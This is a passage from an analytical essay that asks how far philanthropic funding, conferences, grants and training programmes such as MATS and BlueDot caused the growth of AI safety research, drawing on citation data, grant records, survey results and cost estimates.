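The calculation has to allow for the age of the cited papers, because the tied share was higher in earlier years. Suppose that untied papers from 2026 contain 1,000 citations to earlier safety papers, and 400 of these are to tied papers. About 26% of all safety papers have a tie, so one would expect 260, and the ratio of actual to expected citations is about 1.5. But if the tied share was 40% among papers of the age that the 2026 papers typically cite, the expected number is 400 and the ratio is 1, so the apparent preference for funded work would only be a preference for older work.

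A better test would pair each early tied paper with an untied one from the same year, conference and topic, and compare how many outsiders later cited them. Citations from other tied papers should not count, because the argument is about people the funders never paid. Excluding them could matter a great deal, since Gnewuch and colleagues found that company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers all cite their own kind more than the other groups cite them. Many of a well-cited safety paper's citations might come from researchers with the same funders.

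Funders may also choose researchers who would have been influential anyway. Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. But the correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues say funding therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives under 2%.

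No published study seems to have run either test on AI safety funding. The closest is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which examines what alignment researchers mean by "values". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues picked four highly cited papers that shaped technical alignment, including the 2017 paper on human preferences, and gathered 576 papers on value alignment that cited them. After dropping those that used the term only in passing, they kept 94 for close reading.

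Smart and colleagues did not look at funding, and because they chose papers that were already famous, their method could not have found early work that led nowhere. All four papers came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, which again suggests that companies were the more direct source of the seed papers. The papers they dropped also show why raw citation counts would exaggerate influence, since authors often cite a famous paper without building on it. A convincing test would require reading a sample of citing papers and judging whether they use the earlier paper's method or only mention it.

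Even then, citations could not show what would have happened without the cited paper. If two groups were close to the same idea, the first to publish would get the citations, even though the field would have been delayed by only a few months without that group's paper.

### Co-authorship as another channel

Funded researchers can also influence others by working with them. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in safety and ethics, partly because they regard citations as a noisy sign of intellectual influence. In the co-authorship network, the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 53% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so it mostly reflects how many collaborators those authors have, regardless of field. If funders supported some of these people early, counting the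 papers that thank those funders could greatly understate their influence.

The co-authorship network has no information on funding, so it cannot show whether researchers with ties to funders drew their co-authors into safety work. Somebody could mark the researchers who wrote papers tied to a funder, then check whether their co-authors later wrote safety papers without them. But the data leave out every paper that is about neither safety nor ethics. General machine-learning researchers probably wrote many of the papers without a tie, and the data don't record what they were doing before they took up safety or whom they had worked with.

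## Histories of the early conferences and grants

In the first years, field-builders mostly funded meetings, made small grants and introduced people to each other, which papers rarely cite or acknowledge. Programmes, announcements and grant reviews from 2015 to 2017 show who took part and what they did next. If one of these events caused later academic work, people new to AI safety should have started working on it afterwards, for reasons connected with the event. Later papers by people who were already in the field are much weaker evidence.

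### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided money and organisational help. About 80 people attended. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law and ethics, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether machines could rapidly improve themselves beyond human control. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

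Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who already worked on AI risk were there, along with some of the most senior people in AI research. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Francesca Rossi was president of the field's main international joint conference. Several of these senior guests must have taken the subject seriously beforehand, because they helped to organise the conference. The organising committee included Rossi, Stuart Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Horvitz and Selman had earlier chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI.

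Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and attached a list of research priorities. Russell, the institute's president Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote the first drafts, according to FHI. More than 5,000 people signed the letter, but signing takes little effort, so the signatures are poor evidence that anyone changed their research.

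The letter had one traceable effect on public funding. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that a programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The update also mentions a possible link to a military research programme on explainable AI but gives no specific evidence for one.

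Elon Musk's $10 million gift followed within days. CSER (2015) announced it on 15 January and said most of the money would go to technical research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. If that was his real reason, the conference and letter caused the gift, or at least determined its timing.

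However, Musk was already an adviser to CSER and had spoken at the conference. He had also endorsed *Superintelligence*, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*. Without a conference, he might well still have given money to AI safety in 2015, but he would probably have had less reason to spend it on an open competition for academics, since he said that academics' support had persuaded him. The conference therefore probably influenced the form of the gift more than it influenced Musk's interest in the subject.

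Other academic activity was under way at the AAAI conference later that January, where Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI and Toby Walsh ran the first International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. The workshop took place only weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, so Walsh must have planned it before he could have known how that conference would go. A 2015 forum post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream", which implies that 2014 had already been one. *Superintelligence* came out that year, and progress in deep learning was making the subject feel less remote. Both probably helped fill the Puerto Rico guest list.

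### The 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. GiveWell's count of applications is slightly higher, perhaps because it includes some that the institute left out. The institute announced awards of about $7 million in July 2015 and later put the total at $7.1 million, but its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

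| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Strategic research centre, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Learning what people value from their behaviour | about $340,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Training in reasoning for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme in reasoning | $88,050 |
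| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Summit on AI and work | $69,000 |
| AI Impacts | One more year of an existing project | $49,310 |

The Oxford centre and the four conference and education grants received nearly $2 million, leaving an average of roughly $160,000 for each of the other 32 projects. Many were to run for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. That is enough to support part of a student's work or give a professor a reason to try a new topic, but not enough to start a laboratory.

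At least eleven leaders of funded projects appear in the Puerto Rico group photograph, including Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Katja Grace, all four of whom were already thinking about AI risk. Grace's project, AI Impacts, existed before the competition and was also receiving funding from FHI (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Many other grantees, including Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon and Percy Liang at Stanford, are not in the photograph, so the open call evidently reached academics whom the conference had not.

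### Which projects needed the money

In 2017 Open Philanthropy published rough judgements on most of the projects.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without this round |
| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway |
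| 2 training programmes | Likely to be valuable |

If these groups do not overlap, eight projects received no specific verdict. Only nine of the 37 projects, about a quarter, were clearly judged to have depended on the round. The true number could be higher, since the four best projects may also have needed the money.

Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It had also provided about a sixth of the money for the round it was assessing, and one of its two main assessors, Dewey, had helped run the round before joining its staff. Even so, its conclusions were not especially flattering, and it had become more worried about proposals that addressed safety in name while the researchers continued with work they would have done anyway.

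The grantees' publications give some support to that worry. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers, although its list includes a working paper, a technical report and two preprints. Several entries address central problems in AI safety. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", from Russell's project, describes how a person and a machine can work together while the machine learns what the person wants. "Safely Interruptible Agents" presents a way to stop a learning system from taking human interruptions into account when it decides how to act.

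Other entries are much further from the subject. Four papers from Stefano Ermon's project at Stanford are about calculating or sampling probabilities efficiently. Others are about protecting private data, and one improves a method for searching through possible actions. The institute explains how each could eventually help, for instance by making it easier to prove things about a system's behaviour, but such explanations would also fit much of ordinary computer science.

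Most projects were due to start by September 2015. One of Ermon's papers was online in October, and another grantee's paper, on proofs about physical systems controlled by computers, was presented at a conference in January 2016. These dates also make it likely that much of the research for both papers was done before the grants began.

Only four of the listed papers appeared in the 2016 main programmes of ICML and NeurIPS (then called NIPS), two of the three conferences used for the main counts of safety papers. Only one of the four, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", is clearly about alignment. The grant round could therefore have met its goals and still added almost nothing to a narrow count. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review*, a forum review of papers from that year, applied a similar standard by trying to judge whether AI researchers unconcerned about safety would probably have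 written each paper anyway.

Dietterich and Rossi, who both attended the conference and won grants, come closest to being established academics who took up safety after the conference. Dietterich said his grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning situations that a system's designers had not anticipated, and his group published a paper in 2016 on detecting unusual data. Rossi, who had called the programme "much needed", published work on building ethical principles into systems that make decisions for groups. Their statements are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because they made them for the funder's press release as they received the money.

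A better test would use the applicants near the funding cut-off. About eight of the 37 projects were below it when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and six of them later seemed to be going fairly well. Somebody with the reviewers' scores could count the safety papers later written by applicants just above the final cut-off and by those just below it. The two groups should have been about equally interested in safety when they applied, so a later difference could reasonably be attributed to the grants. However, the rejected proposals are confidential, and with so few projects near the cut-off, only a large effect would be detectable.

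### From the grants to *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, released in June 2016, describes five practical problems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't mention the vase. Google and OpenAI employed four of its six authors. Three of the six had links to the 2015 grant round. Christiano and Steinhardt received grants, and Dario Amodei reviewed proposals for Open Philanthropy.

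The grant round could have caused the paper only by drawing these people into safety research or bringing them together. Christiano had been writing about how to control advanced AI before the conference, so the grant round did not draw him into the research. Amodei is a more plausible case. Open Philanthropy thought its grant might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but it was not confident of this, and he was already one of its advisers.

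The paper made up for one gap in the grants. Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the 37 projects. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. *Concrete Problems* then presented safety as a set of research questions for the people building modern machine-learning systems, whose companies paid their salaries.

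The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences can be credited somewhat more plausibly to the 2015 grants than to Open Philanthropy's later grant to OpenAI. Christiano, its first author, had received a grant to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done, including on tasks too complex for people to judge unaided. Jan Leike, a co-author, had written a paper with MIRI researchers under the same programme. The grants may have helped keep both researchers working on related problems. But Christiano was already interested in them, and the experiments needed the staff and computers that OpenAI and DeepMind provided.

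### Berkeley's new centre

Of the early grants, Open Philanthropy's $5.6 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced on 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016), has the best evidence of a counterfactual effect. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $1.5 million spread over ten years, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was fierce. Without Open Philanthropy, the centre would probably have opened later or not at all.

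It is harder to say how much research would have been missing without the centre. Russell had given a talk on the long-term future of AI at Puerto Rico, so he was committed to the subject well before the grant. He and two of the centre's other founding researchers, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, had co-written "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" before the centre opened. They would presumably have written more such papers anyway.

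The grant's main effect on the literature is therefore more likely to have come through students and junior researchers who joined because the centre existed, as Open Philanthropy hoped. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's advisers. A list of the centre's students and what each had planned to study before arriving would be better evidence of the grant's effect than a count of the centre's papers.

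### Asilomar and later conferences

The Future of Life Institute's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, drew about 160 people, twice as many as the Puerto Rico conference. It cost little compared with the grants. The institute spent 6% of its $2.6 million budget for 2016, or about $156,000, on conferences, mostly to prepare for Asilomar. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the research and use of AI.

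The Future of Life Institute concluded that the conference "confirmed that AI safety is part of the mainstream AI community". If so, much of the change happened before the conference. Nobody seems to have published a study tracking which attendees took up safety research afterwards.

If the two conferences had quickly sent many academics into narrow safety research, papers on it should have reached the leading machine-learning conferences within two or three years, but those conferences accepted only nine in 2019. This is a rough check, because attendees could have published elsewhere or worked on safety in the broad sense, which did grow after 2015. The two conferences may also have had a slower effect through students, since someone who began a doctorate in 2017 might not have been publishing regularly until the early 2020s. By then other causes were at work, and it would be nearly impossible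 to separate their effects from those of the Asilomar conference.

Workshops at the main conferences may have reached more researchers. In 2016 the institute co-organised and sponsored one on reliable machine learning at ICML and another on interpretability at NeurIPS. The 2015 grants supported Steinhardt's ICML workshop. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field, but gave no figures. The institute counted 87 grantee workshops, but that total includes events in which grantees only took part. The grants funded 15 workshops and five academic courses.

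Safety events became more regular after that. AAAI began hosting a workshop called SafeAI in 2019, and NeurIPS had one on machine-learning safety in 2022. The nonprofit FAR.AI has run invitation-only alignment workshops since 2023, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in 2025. One would expect more events and larger audiences whether conferences caused the field's growth or resulted from it.

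Invitation-only meetings are especially hard to evaluate, because the organisers choose people who are already interested in safety or seem likely to become so. Attendees would probably publish more on safety than other researchers even if the meeting had no effect. Organisers with more suitable candidates than places could fill the last places by lottery, then compare the later publications of winners and losers. No one appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety.

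### Other young fields

Open Philanthropy also looked for evidence in the history of other fields. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined several fields that philanthropists had tried to grow. He had previously run MIRI and attended the Puerto Rico conference, so he was studying the prospects of a project he was already involved in. He concluded that the usual methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and new centres, often work, but that fields vary hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort.

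Bioethics, the case he studied most thoroughly, is the most encouraging for funders. Philanthropists and other early funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start one of the two leading institutes, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the other, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and the new bioethicists had written the textbooks.

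Funding only partly explains the growth of American bioethics. Heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors' organisations largely declined to answer, which left room for outsiders. In Europe, according to a history by Robert Baker that Muehlhauser quotes, medical organisations kept their authority over the same questions, and bioethicists continued to play a secondary role. Muehlhauser's impression was that American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he thought it hard to know for sure.

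AI safety offered a similar opportunity in 2015, because few machine-learning researchers were working on the long-term risks. But AI companies took up the subject themselves and soon had both the money for research and the AI systems to study. The parallel with bioethics would be closer if the companies had left safety to the philanthropists' grantees.

Geriatrics shows how sustained funding can help an existing field grow. It already had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, when the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to concentrate on it. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research and new centres. Some grants were disappointing, but Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. The American population was also ageing, so demand for geriatrics would have risen anyway.

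The conservative legal movement is a more informative case than a simple success story because funding worked in some parts of it and failed in others. The organiser Henry Manne raised funds for seminars that taught economics to judges and law professors, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also ran a fellowship that paid for economists to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts. The first conservative public-interest law firms achieved little despite millions of dollars from donors. Several foundations changed strategy because of a critical report in 1980, and the next generation of firms did much better.

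The two fields that hardly grew were cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposed building objects atom by atom. Philanthropists helped to keep both going for decades. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged neighbouring scientists, who responded by shutting them out. The Puerto Rico organisers, by contrast, excluded the press and gave leading AI researchers a part in planning the meeting, which may have spared AI safety the same hostility. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that these mistakes mattered much, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful.

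Two stagnant fields are too few to show how often field-building fails. Muehlhauser chose his cases largely because they resembled AI safety and had good sources, and historians seldom write books about fields that never grew. Suppose philanthropists had used the standard methods on 100 young fields, of which 20 grew. If useful histories existed for 15 of the successes and five of the failures, a researcher who read them all would find that the methods had worked in 75% of cases, when the true rate was 20%.

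Knowing the true share of philanthropist-funded fields that grew would not be enough to measure the effect of the money. If 20% of funded fields grew, but so did 20% of similar fields without philanthropists, the funding would have made no difference to a field's chances of growing. Muehlhauser's cases can show that field-building sometimes coincides with rapid growth and suggest how it might help, but they can't show how likely it is to help.

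This gap affected at least one decision about AI safety. When Open Philanthropy funded CHAI in 2016, it drew on its unfinished research into field-building. That research suggested that new academic centres were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts" to build fields, but they may have been just as common in unsuccessful efforts.

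## What researchers say influenced them

Open Philanthropy could not learn what its own grants had done from the history of other fields, so it also surveyed the kind of people it hoped the grants had reached. A physicist who now works on AI safety can remember whether she read a book, joined a student group or got a job offer before she changed subject, which grant records and acknowledgements rarely show. She knows much less about what she would have done otherwise. Surveys are therefore good evidence of how people came into the field, but much weaker evidence of how many would have stayed out without those influences.

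### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to answer a questionnaire about their careers, and 217 of them (90%) did. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the results. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, guesses that it typically took about three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity.

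Most of the people surveyed did or were considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future. Open Philanthropy counted biosecurity and growing effective altruism as longtermist work, as well as AI, so the respondents were not a sample of AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to suggest people with especially promising careers. It preferred people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017 and who were close enough to effective altruism not to find the questions odd. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

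This way of choosing people largely determines how common the influence of effective altruism will look. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 belong to the funder's network. If 80% of them owe their start to effective altruism, but only 10% of the 800 outside the network do, the true share is 24%. A survey of the network alone would find 80%. The 2020 survey can serve its purpose of helping Open Philanthropy compare its community-building efforts, but it can't show what share of AI safety researchers those efforts brought in.

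On average, the respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* suggests that most of the influences they described date from 2015 to 2018. The survey is therefore relevant to the field's early growth but has almost no bearing on the jump in papers in 2024.

### From answers to scores

Rose first asked respondents to think of anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then chose the four factors that had mattered most. This question was open-ended, and answers ranged from medical school to a parent.

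Respondents then rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points". An influence got 1 point if it "slightly helped", 3 if it "helped" and 10 if it "helped a lot", and negative ratings subtracted the same amounts. If a respondent ticked two boxes for one influence, it got the average of the two values.

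An invented respondent shows how this works.

| Influence | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| University group | Helped a lot | 10 |
| Careers adviser | Helped | 3 |
| Book | Slightly helped | 1 |
| Workshop | Slightly hindered, and helped | (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 |

The university group gets 10 of this respondent's 15 points, or two thirds. If the three positive ratings were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead, the same answers would give it 46%. The scale depends on a judgement about how much more "helped a lot" means than "helped", and Rose acknowledges that others might choose different values.

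Finally, respondents chose from the list the three influences that had helped them most. Rose also counted how often they mentioned each influence in their answers to the open questions.

Open Philanthropy calculated each score with and without weighting respondents by how valuable it expected their careers to be. Weighting greatly improved OpenAI's scores, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had helped them. OpenAI's weighted scores therefore partly reflect its hiring of people whom Open Philanthropy already valued.

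All these questions were about doing good in general, so an influence that made a biosecurity researcher more productive counted in the same way as one that led somebody into AI safety. Rose also told respondents to ignore counterfactuals when listing factors. A later part of the survey asked whether something else could have had the same effect, but the published scores don't use those answers.

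### What the respondents credited

The open question produced 867 choices. About 45–50% clearly involved effective altruism or neighbouring communities, including particular people and organisations as well as broad answers such as "EA community". The rest ranged from a supportive family to an open mind.

The most consistently credited influences included Peter Singer's writings, the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, and local and university groups. Singer was a well-known philosopher long before Open Philanthropy existed. Funders paid for some of this activity, but grants may have had little to do with the career of a respondent who credits a book or a friend, so the responses do not show that funders caused half of these careers.

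When respondents considered only the listed influences, they gave organisations most of the credit. That share fell when Rose used the open question and included conversations with particular people.

| Type of influence | Among the 34 on the list | With individual people included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | – | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
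| Groups and forums | 10–20% | about 10% |

The second column is less certain than the first because it relies on a single measure. It still suggests that a list of organisations leaves out much of what influences people, including advice and introductions that grant records would not contain.

No influence received more than 10% of the impact points, and the highest-scoring one received about 40 times as many as the lowest. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as effective as the rest. The results made it doubt this, though the scale understates differences because respondents could not rate one influence that had helped them as more than ten times as helpful as another.

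Even accurate scores would not show what would happen without a given influence, because several influences can each be necessary for the same career, just as a fellowship and a grant can both be necessary for one paper.

### Prompts, memory and gratitude

Open Philanthropy's rank depended heavily on how the question was worded. It came first or second when respondents were given the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Local groups came first or joint first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh with the list.

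The list may have reminded people of help they had forgotten. It may also have led them to answer the easier question of whether they liked an organisation. Rose read 50 respondents' answers closely and found that about 20% contradicted themselves. These respondents named one organisation, work or meeting place among their four most important factors in life, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list.

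These people were trying to recall events from several years earlier while filling in a very long form. People also tend to remember their careers as tidy stories. Someone who got a job in AI safety after a weekend retreat may see the retreat as a turning point and find the months of reading beforehand less memorable. An attendee who stayed in physics would have no reason to remember the retreat that way.

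Gratitude could bias the answers in the same direction. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organisations on the list and could decide the respondents' future grants. Rose encouraged criticism, even if it was based only on a gut feeling, but negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences.

Open Philanthropy recommends mostly ignoring its own place in the ranking, partly because some respondents may have credited it for funding other items on the list, while others may have credited only the organisation they dealt with. Adding Open Philanthropy's score to its grantees' scores would count some of the same help twice.

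The survey reached very few people who had started towards this work and then been put off, so Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories". If a programme attracted ten researchers and drove away five others, a survey of those who stayed would record only the ten.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 60% included at least one programme or organisation her team was funding in their four main influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

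The 60% is a share of respondents, while the 45–50% in 2020 is a share of choices, so the two aren't comparable. If every respondent gave four answers, and those 60% each named just one funded programme, the programmes would account for only 15% of the answers. The 60% also doesn't show that the funding was necessary, because a respondent might have found the field without the university group, and the group might have continued without the grant. To take invented numbers that the survey doesn't rule out, if the programme was essential for half of the 60%, and half of those programmes would have closed without the money, the grants would have been necessary for 15% of the respondents.

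Few respondents credited training in research. Only six of the 329 named MATS, and seven named either of two machine-learning bootcamps run by Redwood Research. MATS was less than two years old at the start of 2023, so few of its alumni could have been in the sample. People may also give more credit to what first interested them in a subject than to the programme that later trained them in it.

Bergal works on the team whose grants the survey was meant to evaluate, and she published the results to encourage more people to run such programmes. She supports the results with career histories from people she thinks are doing valuable work. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety research. He received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund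 in 2022, joined MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

MATS can't have interested Hobbhahn in AI safety, because he had already been preparing to work on it for years. It could still have caused Apollo to exist. A founder said it did in the programme's own alumni survey, and founders are better placed than most people to know. But this is one person's judgement about a career that also involved a book and a grant.

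### The MATS alumni surveys

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said they were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, either in a job or independently.

A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, of whom around 85 did not answer. The share of all alumni working in the field could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 worked in it, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 78% is probably too high because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

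In the same survey, 68% of MATS alumni said they had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

The published figure combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, although "possibly" could mean a chance of one in ten and "probably" nine in ten. If the answers split evenly, and "possibly" is treated as a 25% chance and "probably" as 75%, the expected share of publications that would be missing is 39%, half the published figure. Many of those missing publications would have been forum posts, which the conference counts do not include.

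Some answers were inconsistent. One person who had organised two conferences said that probably no version would have happened without MATS, but also ticked that MATS had sped the outcome up by less than six months and by more than six months. These three answers are incompatible, so they can't all be right even if the person was answering separately for each conference.

Thirty percent of the MATS alumni said they would have attended without any stipend. They were evidently keen to do this research, so some would have found another way into it. But a keen beginner might have produced little without a mentor, and 72 percent of the alumni said that mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

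After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 participants what they might have done that winter instead. In response, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% named such research with a mentor, and 21% named a technology job outside alignment. Participants could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have been doing independent alignment research anyway. This question is more useful because people can more easily name a likely alternative soon after the event than judge years later whether a paper would have existed.

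A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS (2026) used 106 of them to analyse how the programme selects fellows, but gives no response rate. MATS describes the results as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

The employment figures in this analysis are hard to believe. Across all cohorts, about 95% of respondents were recorded as working at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies. At least three quarters would have to fall into both categories, so the coding probably counted many employers twice. The publication figures are more plausible. About two thirds of respondents had published since the programme, and the rate was lower in the latest cohorts, which had had less time to publish.

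Respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30), introducing them to professional contacts (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). According to the analysis, contacts and credentials mattered more than skills. This is true only when the CV, contacts and reference categories are combined, since skills were the most common single answer. The distinction affects how much research the programme adds, because new skills can lead to a paper that nobody would otherwise have written, whereas a better CV may only decide which of two capable applicants gets a job.

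MATS reports 446 past fellows, about 80% of whom work in AI safety or security. It says each 2026 fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. The stipend and computing alone come to $27,000 per fellow. If 80% of fellows go into safety work and none would have otherwise, each added person costs at least about $34,000. If half of them would have done so anyway, the minimum is about $68,000.

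Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, argues that its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. He adds that only about 15% of applicants get in and that many of those rejected are very capable. A fellow may know that she would not have written her paper without MATS, but she can't know what her mentor would have written during those months or who would otherwise have taken her later job. Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would help show how MATS affected the fellows' own work, but it would reveal little about what their mentors would have done.

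### Halving the counterfactual

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers do research projects in small teams, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. For the assessment, Sam Holton estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. That works out to roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

If only half of those people really needed the camp, the rate falls to between 2.5% and 5%, and each added researcher costs $24,000 to $60,000. The assessment's main comparison was with a year's retraining through the Long-Term Future Fund, which it estimated to cost about $53,000, and it concluded that the camp produced researchers at a similar or lower cost. With the halved rate, the top of the camp's range is above $53,000.

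That comparison would be too harsh on the camp, however, because the $53,000 figure is based on the generous assumption that everyone the fund supports becomes a researcher and would not have become one otherwise. Halving the effect of both programmes would double both costs and leave their order unchanged. Self-reports may therefore be adequate for ranking similar programmes if participants exaggerate to about the same degree, but they are much less reliable for estimating how many researchers the field gained.

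According to the assessment, the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to change course because of it may have done so anyway. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, tried to separate these people from the rest. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers 342 participants, at a cost of about £440 each. BlueDot looked them up online instead of relying only on a survey, so people who had lost touch were less likely to be missing from the results.

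At the start of BlueDot's course, 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety. Later, 123 were doing so roughly full time, an increase of 105. But 85 of those 105 had tentative plans to enter the field before taking the course. BlueDot thought most of the other 20 would not have been working on AI safety without it.

| Who counts as added | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who moved into AI safety | 105 | about £1,400 |
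| Only those without earlier plans | 20 | about £7,500 |
| Half of those without earlier plans | 10 | about £15,000 |

The cost rises more than tenfold from the first row to the last, even though the students, the budget and the later jobs are the same in all three. The first row is clearly too favourable, because many people entered AI safety from 2022 onward whether or not they had taken a course. The last could be too strict, because tentative plans often come to nothing, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

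### Modelling workshops and competitions

A workshop changes each participant's career much less than a fellowship does, but it reaches many more people for the same money. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) tries to compare the two in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

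For each participant, the Center for AI Safety multiplied together

time spent on research × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI,

and summed the result over 60 years. It did this once with the programme and once without. The difference between the two totals is the programme's benefit.

In the center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers whose work would otherwise have been irrelevant to safety. It raises the relevance of their research from 0 to 0.01 for the remaining 60 years of their careers. Each researcher adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 research years, so the programme adds 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars.

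The full models give very different results for different programmes.

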